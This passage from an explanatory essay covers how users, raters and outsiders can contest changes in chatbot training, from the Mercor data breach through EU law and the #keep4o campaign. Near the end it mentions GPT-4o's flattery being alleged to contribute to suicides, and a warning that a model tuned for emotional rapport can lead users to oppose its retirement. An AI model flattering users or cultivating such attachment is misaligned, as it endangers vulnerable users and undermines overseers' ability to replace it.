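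Theft is a different risk, and a 2026 breach at Mercor shows how hard it can be to find out what was stolen. Hackers had planted malicious code in LiteLLM, a free software library that connects applications to AI services, to steal login credentials. Mercor confirmed that it was "one of thousands of companies" affected and that outside specialists were investigating (Nolan, 2026, *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI*).

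The extortion gang Lapsus$ claimed to have taken Mercor's data. The samples it published reportedly included internal messages and two videos that appeared to show contractors talking to Mercor's AI systems. Nolan reported the claimed amount as up to four terabytes, while The Record's *Mercor confirms security incident tied to LiteLLM* reported it as hundreds of gigabytes. Mercor did not answer either outlet's questions about the gang's claims.

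The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026) reports that Meta suspended its work with Mercor after the attack, that two other customers, OpenAI and Anthropic, began investigations, and that a class action followed on behalf of more than 40,000 people. TechRepublic's *Meta Pauses Work With Mercor After LiteLLM-Linked Data Breach* (2026) attributes the news about Meta to WIRED. The Next Web also suggested that the attack had exposed AI companies' training methods, but Nolan described reports of stolen customer datasets as unconfirmed. In early April, it was clear that the attack had reached Mercor, but still unknown whether anyone had taken preference judgements.

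Signed batches would help a developer show that nobody had altered its labels in such an attack, but they don't protect against theft. The best defence is for the broker to hold less data. If the broker keeps raters' names and payment details while the developer keeps the judgements under codes, a thief has to break into both companies to connect a person with their judgements. A broker that runs the project as well as paying the raters will usually hold both the identities and the judgements for a while, so the developer could require it to delete the judgements soon after delivery. The broker would then have no copy to check if a rater disputed a rejected task months later, and the rater would have to depend on the records of a developer whose name they might not know.

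## How users, raters and outsiders can contest an adjustment

That rater has no obvious place to take the complaint. Users who dislike a change in a chatbot and researchers who find a fault in one have much the same problem. They all have some legal rights, but lawmakers wrote most of these to protect privacy or employment, and they are poorly suited to disputes about training.

### What users can withdraw

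ChatGPT users can turn off training on their conversations in the settings or through a privacy portal. According to OpenAI, this applies only to new conversations. A Temporary Chat keeps a single conversation out of training. These settings let people stop contributing to the model but give them no influence over it. Pressing thumbs-down to complain about a reply can put that conversation into training even if the user has opted out, and OpenAI doesn't promise to respond.

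The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives users two stronger rights. If a company justifies training on personal data by claiming a legitimate interest, users can object, and the company must stop using their data unless it shows compelling reasons that override their interests. Users can also ask for erasure in some cases, such as after a successful objection. The company has a month to respond, or three in complicated cases, and a dissatisfied user can complain to a data-protection authority.

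Such an authority can act quickly. At the end of March 2023, Italy's authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data, and OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy. The service returned four weeks later, after OpenAI had made several changes, including adding a form for people to object to the use of their data for training.

Votes are harder to erase than account data once a company has unlinked them from the user's ID, as Anthropic does. Under the GDPR, a company that can show it doesn't know whose data it holds doesn't have to erase it on request unless the person provides information showing which data is theirs. A user who kept a copy of the conversation might be able to do this, but most people don't keep one.

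### Why erasure leaves the model unchanged

Even a successful request affects only the stored judgement. By then the judgement may have influenced a reward model, a chatbot and later models trained on the chatbot's responses, none of which contains it as an entry that somebody could delete. To remove its effect, the developer would have to retrain all of those models or use approximate "unlearning" methods, whose results are hard to verify.

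Retraining without one person's vote would also barely change the model's behaviour. Suppose 600 of 1,000 votes favour the sympathetic reply to the panicking user, and β is 0.1. The model gives that reply 98.30% of the time. If the developer erases one of those 600 votes and retrains, the figure falls to 98.27%. If 100 of the 600 voters withdraw together, it falls to 90%. Erasure protects an individual's privacy, but it is effective as a protest only when many people use it at once.

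Regulators can go further than users. The European Data Protection Board, which coordinates national data protection authorities, said in December 2024 that these authorities may order a company to erase a whole model developed with unlawfully processed data, if that is proportionate. In 2021 the US Federal Trade Commission made the photo app Everalbum delete face-recognition algorithms it had built from users' pictures. Such orders apply when a company has misused data or misled people about it, so they would not cover a model trained lawfully on badly chosen judgements.

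### The AI Act's right to an explanation

Article 86 of the AI Act entitles people to "clear and meaningful explanations" of certain decisions about them. The organisation must have made the decision using the output of a system the Act lists as high-risk, such as one for recruitment or credit scoring. The decision must also have legal or similarly significant effects, and the person must believe it harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights.

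The panicking user does not meet the first requirement, because a brisk reply is not a decision about them. Someone might qualify if a lender used a chatbot in refusing them a loan, but the explanation would have to come from the lender. It would have to cover the chatbot's role in the refusal, but not the people whose preferences trained it. The right is more likely to help a rater turned down by an AI interviewer, since recruitment is on the list.

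People can also contest an adjustment in court. Cox mentions lawsuits alleging that GPT-4o's flattery contributed to several suicides. A court can award damages and order a company to disclose records, but it hears such a case only after somebody alleges serious harm, and it may take years to decide.

### The campaign to bring back GPT-4o

Users got a much faster result by complaining in public. On 7 August 2025, OpenAI made GPT-5 the default model in ChatGPT and removed GPT-4o for most users. People protested on X under the hashtag #keep4o. OpenAI reversed its decision within 24 hours (Techzine, *OpenAI to kill off GPT-4o, along with other legacy models*), but restored the model only for paying subscribers (The Decoder, *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow*, 2026).

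In *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, Lai (2026) examined 1,482 English-language posts from the first nine days, which came from only 381 accounts. About 27% expressed attachment to the model as a companion, and 13% described relying on it for work. Lai calls the loss of choice a key catalyst that turned private grievances into a protest about rights, but the study can show only that the two kinds of complaint tended to appear together.

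The protesters gained about six more months of access to GPT-4o. When OpenAI (2026) announced on 29 January that it would retire the model on 13 February, it said that the protesters' feedback had "directly shaped GPT‑5.1 and GPT‑5.2", including the new models' personality and controls for warmth. This is unusually direct evidence that complaints changed later models. But OpenAI didn't say whether it had changed the raters' instructions, the reward weights or something else, so outsiders can't check how much the feedback mattered.

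OpenAI justified retiring GPT-4o partly by saying that only 0.1% of users still chose it each day. That figure probably understates demand, because most users couldn't select the model. If one user in 20 subscribed, 0.1% of all users would be 2% of those who could select it. Subscribers also had less reason to select it after September 2025, when OpenAI confirmed that ChatGPT could switch sensitive conversations to another model regardless of the user's choice.

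The second protest was larger, and OpenAI did not give way. For *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, Wu (2026) collected 61,846 posts from 6,270 accounts between August 2025 and March 2026, and found that activity peaked around the final retirement. Of the posts that made a specific demand, 46% wanted OpenAI to explain itself or take responsibility, 42% wanted access to the model, and about 1% wanted compensation or similar redress. These figures suggest that many protesters wanted OpenAI to account for its decision as well as restore the model, but GPT-4o mini sorted the posts, and Wu has not yet tested how reliably it classified the demands.

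Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* that some users tried to build their own versions. They could not get an exact copy. According to Wu, OpenAI withdrew developers' access to the later ChatGPT version four days after the retirement, and the newest fixed version it still offered dated from November 2024.

### Raters and the Platform Work Directive

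Raters have stronger rights than users on paper, at least in the EU. The EU's Platform Work Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2831* (2024), covers companies that organise paid work through a website or app, at a customer's request, and use automated systems to monitor workers or help make decisions about them. The Left (2024), a group in the European Parliament, had called people who do online microtasks "forgotten" platform workers, but the final definition includes them, as the law firm Arthur Cox explains in *The EU Platform Work Directive* (2026).

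Coverage depends on where the rater works, so a rater in Tallinn working for a Californian broker is covered, but one in Nairobi working for a Paris broker is not. Raters hired through an intermediary must get the same protection as those hired directly. The rules on automated management also apply to the self-employed. An outsourcing company with ordinary staff might argue that it isn't a platform. Product users who vote for free are plainly outside the definition.

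Platforms must tell workers by their first working day what the automated systems monitor, which factors matter most in the systems' decisions, and what can lead to a suspension or a refusal to pay. A human must make any decision to suspend or close an account. If an automated system made or supported a decision to close an account or withhold pay, the platform must give the worker written reasons by the day the decision takes effect. The worker can then ask for a review, and the platform must give a substantiated reply within two weeks.

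If the decision infringed the worker's rights, the platform must correct it or, where that is impossible, pay compensation. The deadline for correcting a decision can fall before the deadline for replying to a request for review. Suppose a broker suspends a rater on 1 March and she asks for a review on 10 March. The broker has until 24 March to reply, but it must correct an unlawful suspension by 15 March, two weeks after imposing it. National laws may have to resolve this conflict.

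These rights don't determine whose judgement of a chatbot's reply was correct. A broker could explain a low quality score and refuse to change it without infringing the rater's rights. A rater who recovers lost pay has no right to have the rejected judgement restored to the dataset. If an employee of the developer quietly reverses a rater's labels without affecting their pay or account, the rater has nothing to appeal and will probably never find out.

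The Directive limits how brokers treat people they suspect of using AI. A broker that relied on software to flag fast work would have to give reasons for removing someone, and could not refuse just because the warning signs are secret. This duty might not apply if a person had read and judged the work without automated help.

Platforms may not use their automated systems to infer workers' ethnic origin, political opinions or religion. This affects audits as well as management, so a broker studying whether conservatives and liberals rate differently could not use software to infer raters' politics from their judgements.

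Member states had until 2 December 2026 to write the Directive into national law, and all but four missed the date, according to *Only four EU countries met the deadline* (Stawiska, 2026). The four were Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia, according to 444's Hungarian report, *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre* (2026). Bulgaria, Sweden and Czechia had adopted parts of the Directive, and about ten states had finished consultations or published plans. In late November, eight states, including Germany, had not published a draft, according to *EU* (2026), a Human Rights Watch statement urging them to act.

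If an EU country misses the deadline for writing a directive into national law, a rater there generally can't enforce the directive against a private company. The European Commission can take the government to court, but this is slow. Human Rights Watch cites the example of Germany, which was fined €34 million in 2025 for missing the December 2021 deadline on a whistleblower directive.

Until then, these raters can use the GDPR to request their data and challenge decisions made entirely by machine. Uber drivers did so in a case they started in the Netherlands in 2020. In 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal found that human involvement in deactivating several of them had been little more than symbolic, and ordered Uber to explain the decisions.

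Judging by Deel's figures, most raters probably work outside the EU. Their options depend on their contracts, local law and the broker's own appeals process. US federal labour law protects employees who act together to improve their conditions, but not independent contractors. AWU-CWA and TechEquity describe non-disclosure agreements as a further barrier. In June 2026 the International Labour Organization adopted a convention on platform work, but it will bind only the countries that ratify it.

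### Channels for outsiders

Outsiders have several places to send a complaint, but little power to make anyone act on it.

| Channel | Who can use it | What it can lead to | Time limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complaint to the EU's AI Office | Companies that build on the model | Demands for documents, tests of the model, an order to correct or withdraw it | None for a decision |
| Complaint to a national authority under the AI Act | Anyone | An investigation | None for a decision |
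| Data access under the EU's Digital Services Act | Researchers whom a regulator has approved | Evidence about risks from very large platforms and search engines | Varies by request |
| Report under EU whistleblower law | Workers, including contractors | An investigation, and protection from retaliation | Feedback in three months, or six in justified cases |
| Comment on OpenAI's Model Spec | Anyone | A change to the written rules | None |

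Anyone who complains under the AI Act has to allege a breach of it. Choosing unrepresentative raters or training a model to be brisk is not a breach. A company that builds on the model could complain that the developer's documentation was missing or false. Extreme flattery might count as harmful manipulation, one of the systemic risks in the EU's Code of Practice, but a complainant would need evidence of large-scale harm.

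Researchers could supply that evidence if they had the data. The AI Act gives them no general right to it. The Digital Services Act does, but it would apply to a chatbot only if the Commission had designated the service as a very large platform or search engine. Enforcement can also be slow. The Commission began proceedings against X in December 2023 and fined it two years later, partly for obstructing researchers' access to public data.

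People inside the process know more about it than researchers do. The AI Office has had an anonymous reporting channel since November 2025, and EU whistleblower protection has covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026. That protection extends to people who work for contractors and subcontractors, and a non-disclosure agreement can't waive it. California's protections for AI whistleblowers cover employees who manage the risk of critical safety incidents, which few raters do. The contractors on OpenAI's Project Lily spoke to a journalist about users' privacy and confusing guidelines, which are far less severe than the catastrophes California's law addresses.

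Commenting on published rules is easier and safer, though training can lag behind a change to the Model Spec.

### A minimal procedure

A developer could combine the useful parts of these channels into one procedure.

| Part | Minimum rule |
|---|---|
| Standing | Raters can challenge decisions about their own judgements, users can challenge replies they received, and anyone can challenge a pattern they can demonstrate with repeatable tests |
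| Record | The reviewer sees the full provenance record; raters see their own entries, the instructions in force and any later edits |
| Reviewer | Someone who took no part in the decision, can overrule it, and has protection from dismissal for doing so |
| Answer | Written reasons within two weeks for a rater and a month for anyone else, with a stated date if tests take longer |
| Remedy | A corrected label or payment, a changed weight, or a return to an earlier model |

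The two-week limit and the reviewer's protection come from the Platform Work Directive, and the one-month limit comes from the GDPR. An outside reviewer would be more credible than an employee. Meta has accepted outside review for another kind of decision. Its Oversight Board can overrule the company on individual posts, though the board's advice on general policy is not binding.

The choice of remedy matters in the earlier case of the chatbot that turned cold. An employee had changed 136 labels from the sympathetic reply to the brisk one. Suppose some users demonstrate the change in the chatbot's behavior with repeated prompts, and the reviewer finds the edits in the record.

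| Remedy | Model gives the sympathetic reply |
|---|---|
| None | 12% |
| Give the 136 labels no weight and retrain | 70% |
| Restore the original labels and retrain | 97% |
| Return to the previous model | 98% |

Ignoring the suspect labels discards 136 real votes for sympathy. Returning to the previous model is the quickest remedy, and took OpenAI about 24 hours in April 2025. But it also undoes every unrelated improvement, and is possible only if the developer has kept the old version. The reviewer could order it as a temporary fix while the developer restores the labels and retrains.

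Organised groups would try to use such a procedure, and they could do damage if complaints counted as votes. Adding 250 votes for the brisk reply to the pool of 1,000 that splits 60 to 40 would cut the model's use of the sympathetic one from 98% to 31%. The number of complaints should therefore affect only how soon a reviewer investigates. The reviewer can then test the claim on a random sample of users, most of whom won't have heard of the campaign. A sincere and popular demand can also be unsafe. *Keep4o* supporters wanted a model that is now the subject of lawsuits over suicides, and *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) cites a researcher's warning that a model tuned for emotional rapport can lead its users to oppose its retirement. Reviewers need the power to refuse such demands, and should have to give reasons when they do.

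The cost of handling complaints depends mostly on how many lead to retraining. ChatGPT has more than 900 million users, according to Cox. If one in 100,000 complained each week and each complaint took half an hour to review, OpenAI would need about 110 full-time reviewers. A company of its size could afford that, and it could reduce the work by grouping complaints about the same behaviour. Retraining is far more expensive than review, so the reviewer should order it only when the record or a smaller test points to a specific fault. A small developer might share a reviewer with others.

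Trade secrets are a better reason to limit who sees the record than to refuse a review. Under the Platform Work Directive, courts can order platforms to disclose confidential evidence and must have ways to protect it. A developer's reviewer could examine reward weights in private and publish only the finding. Raters need to see the instructions they were judged by, which they have usually read already. Other people's conversations and raters' identities can't be made private again after a leak, so they need more protection than reward weights, which a company can change.

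A developer that adopted this procedure voluntarily could drop it after the first ruling it disliked. Dropping it would be harder if the developer wrote the procedure into its terms for users and its contracts with brokers, and gave raters the right to enforce those contracts directly. A complainant could then sue over a missed deadline or an ignored ruling without having to prove that the model's behaviour was unlawful.
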